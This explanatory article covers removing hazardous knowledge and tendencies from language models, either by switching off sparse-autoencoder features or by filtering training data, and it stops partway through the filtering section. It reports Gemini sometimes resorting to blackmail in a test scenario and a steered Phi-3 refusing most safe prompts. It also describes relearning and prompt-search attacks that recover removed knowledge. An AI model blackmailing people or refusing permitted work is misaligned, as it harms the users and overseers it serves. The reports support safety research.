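# Removing unwanted behaviour from language models by switching off internal features or by filtering training data

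## What features, ablation and data filtering are

A large language model is a computer program that learns to write by predicting the next word across a vast collection of text. It learns whatever helps with that prediction, including knowledge and habits that its developer may not want. In data filtering, the developer removes unwanted material from the collection before training. In feature ablation, researchers work on the trained model. They find features, which are directions in the model's internal activity that represent recognisable concepts, and switch off the ones behind the unwanted behaviour.

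A developer may want a model that knows biology but not how to make pathogens more dangerous. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) sorts such knowledge by hazard. The fact that mitochondria power the cell is at the harmless end, and a recipe for smallpox is at the dangerous end. Expert virology is in between, including reverse genetics, the techniques for reconstructing a virus. The paper proposes removing expert virology, because much of the most dangerous knowledge depends on it, while keeping as much general biology as possible. A developer could filter the training text to drop virology papers, or edit the finished model by looking for features that respond to virology and suppressing them. Researchers call the subject the model should not know the forget domain, and the subjects it should still know the retain domain. They use "unlearning" to mean changing an already trained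 model so that it no longer shows some knowledge or ability.

### Capabilities and tendencies

Knowledge of how to rebuild a virus is a capability, but other unwanted behaviours are tendencies, or things a model is inclined to do. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes two examples in the company's Gemini models. When researchers ask Gemini to summarise documents from 2026, it sometimes expresses doubt that the year is 2026, and in a contrived test scenario it sometimes resorts to blackmail.

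Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) formalised the distinction between capabilities and tendencies mathematically in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. In their account, more capability always helps with a task, but a tendency has an ideal range, and a model can fail by being above or below it. One of their test questions offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best, and a model can miss it by being too cautious or too reckless. Removing a capability therefore has a simple target, which is performance no better than guessing. Correcting a tendency can go too far, for example if a model that used to doubt the date starts believing every date it reads.

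The two are also hard to separate in practice. Olmo 3, an open model that Google DeepMind used for comparison, did not blackmail in the same scenario, and the team thinks this is probably because it was not capable enough. The best-known removal experiments concern knowledge of biology or medicine, and their success is weak evidence that the same method would stop blackmail.

### How a model is built and trained

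A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result to it, so at any point the stream is the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Attention layers carry information from one token's stream to another's, while MLP layers work on one token at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

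The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever a layer writes there persists until a later layer deletes it. The stream is a convenient place to intervene because every later layer reads the altered vector.

Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token over an enormous body of text, and it acquires most of its knowledge this way. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it trains on example responses, often written by another model, called the teacher. Developers usually follow this with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and SFT together and not from the later stages, though that may not hold for other model families. Developers can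 filter the data for both pretraining and SFT. They would filter dangerous knowledge mainly from the pretraining text, but for a tendency like blackmail, the SFT responses are the natural place to start.

### Finding a feature and switching it off

Switching off a neuron, an individual unit of a layer, can affect more than the unwanted behaviour because one neuron can serve several unrelated purposes. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a small model in which a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Turning it off to remove the Korean would also damage the model's handling of the other three.

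Their remedy was a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite the model's internal activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. If x is the activity vector at one token, the SAE computes

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x ≈ W_dec f + b_dec

The SAE learns the numbers in the matrices W and the vectors b. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so each feature is either off or on at some positive strength f_i. Each column of W_dec is a direction d_i of length 1. The second line therefore means that x is roughly a constant plus f_1 times d_1, plus f_2 times d_2, and so on through the dictionary. In the SAE that Bricken and colleagues examined most closely, x had 512 numbers and f had 4,096.

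Training minimises the squared difference between x and its rewritten version, plus a penalty of λ times the sum of all the feature strengths. The penalty pushes most features to zero on any given token. No one chooses the SAE's concepts in advance. People, or other language models, name each feature after training by reading the passages on which it fires. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, identified one feature in Google's small Gemma model that fires on text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation.

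Ablation sets a feature's strength to zero while the model runs:

x' = x − f_i d_i

This subtracts the one feature's contribution and leaves the rest of x unchanged, including whatever the SAE failed to capture. Keeping that uncaptured part matters, because when Farrell and colleagues replaced a Gemma 2 model's activity with the SAE's full reconstruction of it, the model's loss (its error in predicting the next token) rose by at least 0.86, a large increase.

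Clamping fixes the feature at a chosen value instead, often a negative one. To hold it at −c, the edit is

x' = x − (f_i + c) d_i

Farrell and colleagues applied this only at tokens where the feature was already active, and they turned to negative values because ablating the natural-selection feature had no noticeable effect. Steering instead adds or subtracts a fixed amount of some direction, x' = x + αv, however strongly the concept is present. The direction v need not come from an SAE. Researchers often compute it as the model's average activity on one set of prompts minus its average on a contrasting set.

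This example uses invented numbers to show what these edits do and where they go wrong. Suppose the stream had only two dimensions, with a "pathogen" feature along (1, 0) and a "vaccine" feature along (0.6, 0.8), both directions of length 1. If both features are on at strength 5, the activity vector is (5, 0) + (3, 4) = (8, 4). A later layer can measure activity along the vaccine direction by multiplying the matching entries of the direction and the activity vector, then adding the products: 0.6 × 8 + 0.8 × 4 = 8.

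| Edit to the pathogen feature | Activity vector | Pathogen strength | Reading along the vaccine direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (8, 4) | 5 | 8 |
| Ablation | (3, 4) | 0 | 5 |
| Clamping to −20 | (−17, 4) | −20 | −7 |

Subtracting 5 along the pathogen direction unintentionally lowers the vaccine reading by 3. One could call this a correction, because the vaccine feature's true strength was 5 and the overlap had inflated the reading to 8. However, the later layers may have learned to work with the inflated reading. Clamping can't be called a correction, because it lowers the reading to −7, which is 12 below the true strength.

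Directions at right angles would not interfere like this. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that a space can hold only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. If a model has more features than dimensions, some of them must overlap, which is called superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observed this in a tiny network with five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, when each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Sparse features are rarely active at the same time, so the benefit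 of storing more of them outweighs the occasional interference.

Real models have far more dimensions, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Two features in a real residual stream can therefore overlap much less than the pair in the table. Elhage, Hume and colleagues were unsure how much of what they found in toy models applies to real networks.

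### Filtering the data

Document filtering keeps or drops whole documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built such a filter to remove biology text that could help with weapons. They used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. More than 91% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged, so the filter kept them. One version of the filter removed all flagged documents, while a less strict version sent them to a classifier, a small model that scores how likely a text is to belong to the forget domain.

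Filtering whole documents is imprecise, though. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. One text in their collection is about hydroponic farming and mentions E. coli and salmonella in passing. A document filter has to keep or drop the whole article, while a token filter can act on just the few words about disease. Rathi and Radford tried two kinds of token filtering. With loss masking, the model still reads the flagged tokens but isn't trained to predict them. With removal, a placeholder replaces each flagged token. Masking keeps the surrounding text coherent, but the model may still form some internal representation of the forget domain from the words it reads. Removal avoids this by hiding those words from the model, but it leaves holes in the text.

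Every filter makes mistakes, removing some harmless documents and missing some in the forget domain. Precision is the share of the removed material that belonged to the forget domain, and recall is the share of the forget domain that the filter removed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 documents are about dangerous virology. A filter that removes 120 documents, 90 of them rightly, has a precision of 75% and a recall of 90%. Lowering the classifier's threshold might make it remove 300 documents, 98 of them rightly and 202 of them harmless. Recall would rise to 98%, but precision would fall to 33%. Low recall leaves dangerous virology in the training data, while low precision means the model also loses ordinary biology. Rathi and Radford mostly set their threshold to maximise F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, while O'Brien and colleagues chose to over-filter.

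### Testing a removal

A good removal gets rid of the behaviour, leaves other abilities alone and lasts. Researchers usually test whether dangerous knowledge is gone with WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions that Li and colleagues built with specialists in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Publishing dangerous questions would be a hazard, so they wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous kind, is closely related to it or forms a component of it. One biology question is about what it means that captive bats harbour less antibiotic resistance than bats living close to people. A model that does badly on WMDP probably lacks knowledge a weapon-maker would need, but doing well does not necessarily make a model dangerous, since it may be unable to put the facts together.

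WMDP scores can overstate what a model knows. The biology part has 1,273 questions, and guessing gets about 25% of them right. The small Gemma model that Farrell and colleagues tested scored 44%, but it got only 172 questions (13.5%) right in all 24 possible orders of the options. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, which is more than the Gemma model scored. They therefore also used a reduced set of 868 questions, which left out questions that three other models could answer from the options alone.

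To test the other abilities, researchers mostly use MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on 57 topics from law to physics. An average over all the topics can hide damage close to the target, so O'Brien and colleagues reported two scores. One covered the 53 topics furthest from the filtered material, and the other covered high-school and college biology, which is harmless but would be the first to suffer from careless removal. They left virology out of both because it overlaps too much with WMDP. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), which proposes a new unlearning method, still uses WMDP and MMLU together.

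Neither test shows whether a removal will last. A model may score at chance on WMDP because the knowledge is gone, or because the knowledge is still there but something blocks access to it. In a relearning test, researchers fine-tune the model on the forget domain and measure how much of the ability returns and how fast. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) is an early example. For knowledge learned in pretraining, its attack recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy after every unlearning method tested that had left the model's other abilities largely intact.

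The usual summary measure is the relearning gap, which is accuracy after relearning minus accuracy after unlearning. If a model falls from 60% to 28% and climbs back to 55%, the gap is 27 points. The gap can mislead because it also depends on how far unlearning lowered accuracy. A model that fell only to 45% has a gap of just 10 points when it reaches the same 55%, so it looks more resistant to relearning even though unlearning merely changed it less. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares models at nearly equal starting accuracy. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that some models recovered little because unlearning had broken them altogether.

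When a filtered model "relearns" a topic, it is learning it for the first time. Anyone who can fine-tune a model can teach it nearly anything with enough text, so the useful measure is how much text that takes. Rathi and Radford measured how much training a filtered model needed to match an unfiltered one on medical text. O'Brien and colleagues kept training their filtered models on the forget domain for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, longer than any comparable earlier test they could find.

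## The case for switching features off

Developers often discover an unwanted behaviour only after training a model. Data filtering can't help at that point unless they repeat the training, which is slow and expensive for a large model. Switching off a feature needs no retraining. If someone has already trained a sparse autoencoder for that model, developers only have to add a small calculation at one layer, and they can later strengthen it, weaken it or remove it.

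Supporters of this approach also want to see what they are changing. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts huge numbers of weights that nobody can interpret. Farrell and colleagues hoped that editing interpretable features would make developers more confident that they had removed knowledge from a model and not just hidden it. Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, that a safety team can audit a feature by looking up the text on which it fires before deciding to suppress it.

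Some requests to change a model can only come after training. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji, 2026) gives the example of the EU's right to erasure, which lets people ask a company to delete their personal data. Retraining a model for each request would be impractical.

All these advantages depend on finding features that matter for the unwanted behaviour and for little else.

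### Choosing the features, the layer and the strength

Researchers usually start by running two collections of text through the model, one from the forget domain and one from the retain domain, and recording which SAE features fire on which tokens. Farrell and colleagues discarded any feature that fired on more than about 1% of the retain tokens, then ranked the rest by how often they fired on the forget text and took the top 10, 20 or 50. In a hypothetical example, a feature for scientific prose fires on 30% of the forget tokens and 4% of the retain tokens, while a feature for viral genomes fires on 6% and 0.1%. The rule drops the first feature, although it is more common in the forget text, and keeps the second.

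The choice of retain text strongly affects which features rank as selective. Farrell and colleagues used Wikipedia articles, which rarely mention biology, so a feature for harmless cell biology could look as selective as one for dangerous virology. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues, 2025) used safe biology papers instead, which makes the ranking favour features specific to the dangerous material.

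Counting how often a feature fires ignores how strongly it fires. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, therefore ranked features by their mean squared strength. Zeroing a feature of strength f moves the activity vector by a distance f. If the model's output shifts in proportion, the KL divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions, grows with f². Under that assumption, the average influence of feature i on a body of text is

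influence = (‖u_i‖² / 2σ²) × average of f_i²

where u_i is the shift in output per unit of the feature and σ is a fixed noise level. The ranking uses only the last term, so it can still misjudge a feature whose u_i is unusually large or small. Muhamed and colleagues divided each feature's score on the forget text by its score on the retain text, kept the features with the highest ratios, and chose the most active of those. With clamps of equal strength, this selection lowered accuracy on dangerous biology by 8% more on average than Farrell and colleagues' ranking did, at a similar cost to general knowledge.

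Farrell and colleagues also used the test questions to choose features. For each question, they estimated how much every feature pushed the model towards the right answer, clamped the 20 most important features one at a time, and discarded those that spoiled answers to unrelated questions. On one model this gave slightly fewer side effects. The method risks overfitting, because features chosen on particular questions may have little effect on the model's answers to other questions about the subject.

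The next step is to read descriptions of the features, often on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes descriptions written by language models. Muhamed and colleagues found that descriptions alone can be enough. They searched for "Biology" and "Cybersecurity", took the 20 best matches for each, and got better results than several methods that had used forget text. But descriptions can also mislead, causing someone who chooses by label to miss relevant features. In *CRISP*, Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) found that a Gemma feature labelled on Neuronpedia as being about flowers also fired on text about viral replication. Another, labelled as being about financial crises, fired on text about poisoning and terrorism.

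Developers have no reliable rule for choosing the layer, so they have to compare layers again for each model. In *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried six of the 26 layers in a small Gemma model, and layer 3 gave the largest fall in cybersecurity knowledge. In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) tested every layer of four small models and found large differences between layers but no pattern that held across models.

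The size of the dictionary also matters, but a larger one isn't always better. Hatua and colleagues taught their models facts about invented authors from the TOFU test set, then tried to make them forget some of those authors. They measured selectivity as the rise in loss on the forget set divided by the rise on the retain set. Enlarging the dictionary from about 4,000 to 64,000 features raised selectivity from 1.08 to 5.52 in GPT-2 Large but lowered it slightly in GPT-2 Small, from 2.34 to 2.03. Goyal and colleagues found that a larger dictionary made their edits to reduce toxic language in Gemma worse, because one toxicity feature had split into several narrower ones.

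These results are probably consistent. Goyal and colleagues steered with one feature at a time, so when a concept had split across several features, they missed the rest of it. Hatua and colleagues suppressed between 50 and 500 features at once, enough to cover the whole concept. When Goyal and colleagues steered with the sum of the toxicity features, the larger dictionary worked almost as well as the smaller one.

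Finally, researchers choose how strong to make the edit. They try a range of values, measure both domains at each one, and look for a value that removes the unwanted behaviour while barely changing the other scores.

### The first test on dangerous biology

Farrell and colleagues ran the early test that most later studies respond to. They first trained an SAE with about 16,000 features on the ninth layer of Gemma 2B, an 18-layer model that Google had tuned to follow instructions. The natural-selection feature, number 9163, reached a strength of 10.88 on text related to WMDP's biology questions, compared with 2.6 on the same amount of ordinary web text.

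Their test case was the question about antibiotic resistance in captive bats. The correct option is that human activity exerts selective pressure, which increases the potential for bats to carry resistant bacteria. Feature 9163 fired mainly on the words of that option. The researchers then fixed the feature at a series of values:

| Value of feature 9163 | Effect on the model's answer |
|---|---|
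| 0 (ablation) | Still over 99% sure of the correct option |
| −5 | Almost no change |
| −10 to −15 | Confidence in the correct option begins to fall |
| About −20 | Over 99% sure of a wrong option |

The clamp did not lower scores on unrelated MMLU questions at values down to −30. Clamping randomly chosen features that were active on the same question either had no effect or caused much more collateral damage, so the choice of feature clearly mattered.

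The clamped model still behaved differently from one that had never learned the fact. Such a model would guess, and would get about 18 of the 24 possible orderings of the options wrong. The clamped model got 19 wrong, but in the original ordering it was as confident in the wrong answer as it had been in the right one before clamping. For other combinations of feature and question, the number of orderings it got wrong ranged from 2 to 24.

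Farrell and colleagues did not establish why ablation failed. One possible reason is that ablation makes a much smaller edit than clamping. At a token where the feature has strength 1, ablation subtracts 1 unit of its direction, while clamping to −20 subtracts 21. The first of those 21 units removes the feature, and the other 20 push the activation in the opposite direction. The model may hold the same information in other features, so removing one makes little difference, while the much larger push may disrupt how later layers process the subject.

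The researchers tested this possibility by using the biology features only as a trigger: whenever one fired, they clamped a randomly chosen feature instead. In the newer Gemma 2 2B, the random features worked much worse than the biology features and caused more damage. In the original Gemma 2B, the random features worked about as well. For that model, at least, the edit may have been a general disruption triggered by biology text.

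Clamping a single feature affects only some of the questions, so the team also clamped many at once. They used Gemma 2 2B with a public layer 3 SAE from Google's Gemma Scope collection, and tested the model on questions it had answered correctly in every order of the answer choices. Clamping 10 to 20 features removed a large share of those correct answers. Clamping 10 features raised the loss on ordinary web text less than clamping 20 or 50 did.

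Farrell and colleagues compared clamping SAE features with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues had published with WMDP. RMU fine-tunes the weights in a few layers so that text to be forgotten produces activity close to a random vector, while text to be retained produces nearly the same activity as before. The two methods removed similar amounts of biology knowledge. Clamping lowered accuracy more on unrelated MMLU subjects but raised the loss on web text less. After RMU, the original Gemma 2B chose option A for 62% of questions, up from 25%. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either SAEs or the way researchers intervene with them would have to improve a lot before feature editing could match fine-tuning.

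### Clamping less often

Farrell and colleagues' clamp acted whenever a selected feature was above zero, so even a faint activation on harmless text triggered it at full strength. Khoriaty and colleagues required the activation to pass a small threshold. Their first method, Clamp Prime, clamps each feature that passes it. When any of the biology features passes the threshold, their second method, Refusal Clamp, instead sets one other feature, which Neuronpedia associates with refusal, to a large negative value.

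They tested both on the base version of Gemma 2 2B, using a sparse autoencoder at layer 7. They measured general knowledge with four unrelated MMLU subjects.

| Model | WMDP biology | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% |

To rank the methods, Khoriaty and colleagues subtracted the 25% accuracy expected from guessing and calculated what share of the remaining accuracy each model kept. They then multiplied the share of general knowledge kept by the share of dangerous knowledge lost. Refusal Clamp scored 0.82, keeping 88% of the general knowledge and losing 94% of the dangerous knowledge. RMU scored 0.81, keeping all of the general knowledge and losing 81% of the dangerous knowledge. A developer who cared a little more about general knowledge would prefer RMU. The comparison also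 slightly favoured the clamps, because they used Wikipedia as the retain text when training RMU but used safe biology to choose which features to clamp.

Refusal Clamp is also odd because it sets a refusal feature to a large negative value, which should, if anything, make the model less likely to refuse. When Khoriaty and colleagues attacked the clamped model with an automated search for prompts that would bring back the dangerous answer, the model produced gibberish. The clamp's effect therefore looks more like that of the random-direction edits to Gemma 2B than like a refusal. The RMU model also produced gibberish under this attack, which the researchers thought was too weak to show that either method was robust.

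### Suppressing toxic language

Developers may want to remove a model's tendency to swear and use insults without removing its understanding of those words. Goyal and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. They ran a string of profanities through each model, found the features that fired most often, and discarded the irrelevant ones by hand. They then gave the models 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic replies, and an automatic classifier scored the replies for toxicity from 0 to 1.

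Ablation had some effect here, unlike in the biology test. It lowered the average toxicity score by about 0.14 in GPT-2 and by 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma. DPO, a standard method that fine-tunes a model on pairs of better and worse replies, lowered the score more.

Steering worked better. The researchers tried it at every token, throughout any input in which the feature fired, and only at the tokens where it fired. At the highest strengths, steering at every token brought GPT-2's toxicity close to zero, a larger reduction than DPO or any other method in the comparison achieved, but nearly all of the model's text became incoherent. Restricting steering to inputs or tokens where the feature fired preserved much more fluency but removed less toxicity. With Gemma, the strongest steering at every token cut toxicity to 0.11 and left the writing about as fluent as before.

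Both models kept almost the same scores on seven standard benchmarks, and the largest drop was about 6%, for GPT-2 on one test. This is limited evidence that the models kept their abilities, because most of these benchmarks ask a model to choose between given options, which it may still do when it can no longer write a sensible paragraph. GPT-2 Small also scores close to chance on several of them, so its scores had little room to fall.

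After steering, the instruction-tuned Gemma could still explain the history of a swear word and why racial slurs cause harm, although it garbled some of the words themselves. For this tendency, steering changed the model's behaviour but not its knowledge, as the researchers intended.

### Damage to unrelated abilities

The strongest evidence of collateral damage comes from an experiment that turned features up. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini refuse dangerous requests more often. They asked it how to make a Molotov cocktail and listed the features that fired when it refused, of which there were fewer than 100. They tested promising ones on 250 other prompts and chose feature 22373, which raised refusals most consistently. They fixed it at a high value throughout every conversation.

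| Percentage of cases | Unedited | Fixed at 10 | Fixed at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 58.3 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| Safe prompts refused | 6.0 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | 55.9 | 42.7 | 32.6 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 65.0 | 60.1 | 53.8 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 82.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

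The extra refusals of safe prompts are an understandable problem, but the falls in the last three rows are stranger. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so the lower scores came from wrong answers. The model had become strongly biased towards option C on MMLU, and its scores fell in subjects unrelated to safety, such as mathematics.

In a test of whether refusal itself caused the drop in benchmark scores, turning up a feature for Western philosophy instead also lowered them, in some cases by more. The edited model also claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Turning up a refusal feature in Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model from Meta, lowered its MMLU score from 68.0% to 59.1% and its school maths score from 78.9% to 60.7%. The damage therefore seems to come from this way of steering rather than from any special link between safety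 and ability.

A plain instruction to consider safety before answering cut successful multi-turn attacks to 29.4%, slightly better than the strongest steering, and left the MMLU score at 68.0%. But steering did much better on single unsafe prompts, where the instruction raised refusals only to 69.5%.

Wang and colleagues found the same kind of damage when they subtracted 200 units of a cyber-threat feature from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. Accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell from 37.6% to 29.9%, but MMLU accuracy also fell, from 56.8% to 35.8%, and the scores on school maths and TruthfulQA fell to zero. RMU did better on every measure, lowering cybersecurity accuracy to 27.1% and MMLU accuracy only to 56.0%.

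In all of these failures, the edit applied to every prompt. Farrell and colleagues clamped features only on tokens where they were active, and this did much less harm. O'Brien and colleagues themselves suggested steering only on prompts where it is needed.

### Deciding when to intervene

Muhamed and colleagues built that idea into a method called Dynamic SAE Guardrails. For each input, it calculates the share of tokens on which at least one selected feature fires. If the share is above a threshold, the method clamps every selected feature to a large negative value at every token, even where it did not fire. Otherwise, the model runs unchanged. The researchers set the threshold at the 95th percentile of this share in ordinary text, so about one ordinary passage in 20 would set off the guardrail by mistake.

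Muhamed and colleagues tested this on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, using the 522 WMDP biology questions that it answered correctly in every order of the answer choices. They tuned each method to remove as much biology knowledge as possible while keeping at least 99% of the correct answers to similarly chosen MMLU questions. The model still answered 50.0% of the biology questions correctly after RMU, 59.2% after Farrell and colleagues' method, and 29.6% with the guardrails, which is close to guessing. When they removed the threshold and clamped the same features on all inputs, general knowledge fell at high strengths. This suggests that most of the improvement came from clamping the features only on inputs that passed the threshold.

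The guardrails also did well when the forget and retain texts were very similar. In one test, both were BBC news articles. The model lost 98.5% of its ability to answer questions about the articles it was meant to forget, but only 4.2% of its ability to answer questions about the others. Its ability to recite the forgotten articles word for word fell by only 44%, so a guardrail that blocks questions about a text may not stop a model from reciting it.

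The approach can also work without SAE features. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a way to redirect a model's activity away from the topic it should forget without changing its weights. In Zephyr 7B, this lowered accuracy on cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, while the MMLU score fell by less than one point.

Muhamed and colleagues also ran a relearning test, fine-tuning the models on the biology questions themselves for 10 rounds. The RMU model's score recovered quickly, while that of the model with guardrails recovered slowly. When the guardrails were also active during the fine-tuning, its score stayed near chance for about six rounds. The test applies only to attackers who fine-tune through the company's own service and can't touch the guardrails. Anyone who has the model's files can delete them. Khoriaty and colleagues acknowledge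 the same weakness in their clamps and say that this kind of steering requires a developer to keep the weights private.

### Writing the edit into the weights

Ashuach and colleagues designed CRISP for models whose weights other people can download. They first pick SAE features that fire much more often on the forget text than on the retain text and whose total strength is also much higher there. They then fine-tune the model to lower those features on forget text, keep its activity on retain text close to the original, and still write coherently about the subject. The fine-tuned model doesn't need the SAE, so an attacker has no separate component to remove.

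On Llama 3.1 8B, CRISP lowered accuracy on WMDP biology from 68.3% to 30.9%. Accuracy on school and college biology, the harmless knowledge closest to the target, fell from 76.8% to 74.1%. RMU did worse on both, lowering WMDP biology only to 34.5% and school and college biology to 67.8%. CRISP's advantage was smaller in cybersecurity, where RMU kept more of Llama's general knowledge.

CRISP still reduced fluency. Ashuach and colleagues asked the models to write about topics such as genetics and infection, and another language model graded the text from 0 to 2. Llama's average fell from 1.24 to 0.56 after RMU and to 0.77 after CRISP, the more careful edit. Even the smaller drop was more than a third, and multiple-choice tests would not have detected it.

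Other methods write features into the weights in different ways. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, edit the weights directly, without any fine-tuning. An MLP layer's output is a weighted sum of stored vectors:

MLP(x) = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + … + a_n v_n

The numbers a_i depend on the input, while the vectors v_i are part of the model's weights. An SAE trained on the layer's output can therefore split each stored vector into features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the vectors that contained a strong trace of a concept such as Harry Potter, set the concept's features to negative values, rebuilt the vectors, and put them back into the model. They left the other vectors alone because rebuilding a vector adds a small error.

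In Gemma 2 2B, the PISCES method left 14.3% of the model's original accuracy on questions about the erased concepts, compared with 21.8% for RMU. It preserved 84.1% of the accuracy on closely related subjects, compared with 77.2% for RMU. It was also 28% to 38% more resistant to relearning than earlier methods. The erased concepts were mostly familiar ones with recognisable vocabulary, which may be easier to find in the weights than the expert virology in WMDP.

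Wang and colleagues' own method, SSPU, builds on RMU, which pushes activity on forget text towards an arbitrary random vector. SSPU instead picks a random vector from the directions of the features least related to the topic. It also penalises weight changes outside the directions of the most relevant features. Rewording the cybersecurity questions as stories, role play or hypothetical cases raised the accuracy of the model with plain steering to between 33% and 42%, while the SSPU model stayed at or below 25%, the level of guessing.

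The table sets the best results on dangerous knowledge beside RMU's result in the same study. Each score is a percentage.

| Study | Model and subject | WMDP before → after | WMDP after RMU | MMLU before → after | MMLU after RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khoriaty and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, biology | 58.6 → 27.2 | 31.5 | 57.1 → 53.5 | 58.3 |
| Muhamed and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, biology | 100 → 29.6 | 50.0 | 100 → 99.3 | 99.5 |
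| Ashuach and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, biology | 55.3 → 29.7 | 27.8 | 46.3 → 46.3 | 42.8 |
| Ashuach and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, biology | 68.3 → 30.9 | 34.5 | 61.2 → 60.3 | 59.5 |
| Wang and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, cybersecurity | 37.6 → 23.9 | 27.1 | 56.8 → 55.6 | 56.0 |

Muhamed and colleagues' scores start at 100 because they counted only questions that the unedited model reliably got right, so their row isn't directly comparable with the others. RMU's results also vary widely, partly because each team tuned it differently and allowed a different loss of general knowledge. Even so, several teams have now matched or beaten RMU by switching off features, which Farrell and colleagues could not do in 2024. All of the models tested are small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

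### Forgetting one person

Virology is a broad subject, and an ordinary SAE is likely to have features for it. Information about a single person is much harder to isolate. Zehavi and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to SAE training, which rewards accurate reconstruction of the model's activity and so favours features that capture the largest variations. In a small Qwen model that had learned about TOFU's invented authors, the three main directions of background activity carried about 329 times as much variation as the three main directions left in the forget text after the researchers removed that background. An SAE can therefore reconstruct the activity well while capturing almost nothing specific to the invented authors.

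Their alternative, SCALPEL, changes what the SAE learns. The researchers rewrote the facts about each author in many forms, including biographies, questions and translations into other languages and back. They then trained the SAE to represent these versions alike, but differently from text about authors the model should remember. They scored the best features by dividing their average activity on text about the target author by their average activity on background text. The score was about 1.9 for an ordinary SAE and 24.5 for SCALPEL.

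On three models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, subtracting SCALPEL's features removed knowledge of the authors with far less damage than subtracting ordinary SAE features, and the results were competitive with RMU's. However, SCALPEL loses some of the convenience of editing a finished model, because the developer has to train a new SAE on text about the people the model should forget.

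## The case for filtering the training data

Every edit described so far starts from a model that has already learned the unwanted material, so someone may be able to recover it. A model trained on no texts about reconstructing viruses has no such knowledge to recover. An attacker would have to train it on the subject, which takes suitable texts as well as computing power.

That advantage matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. Once a developer publishes the parameters, it can't recall the copies or see what people do with them. Companies that keep their parameters private have a reason to filter too, because a refusal shows only that a model declined on that occasion, not that it lacks the ability. *Deep Ignorance* by O'Brien and colleagues, one of the largest public experiments on filtering out dangerous knowledge, argues that if a model resists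 many kinds of tampering, it probably lacks the ability altogether.

### From a definition to a trained model

A developer first has to decide what counts as the forget domain. Rathi and Radford defined medicine mainly by the topics in the medical exams they planned to use as tests. Their definition covered symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology, but left out psychiatry, public health, pregnancy and childcare.

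Nobody can apply such a definition by hand to hundreds of millions of documents. The developer therefore gets labels for a sample, either from papers that experts have already sorted or from a large language model, and uses them to train a classifier that takes much less compute to run. The classifier scores every document, and the developer removes those that score above a chosen threshold and trains the language model on the rest.

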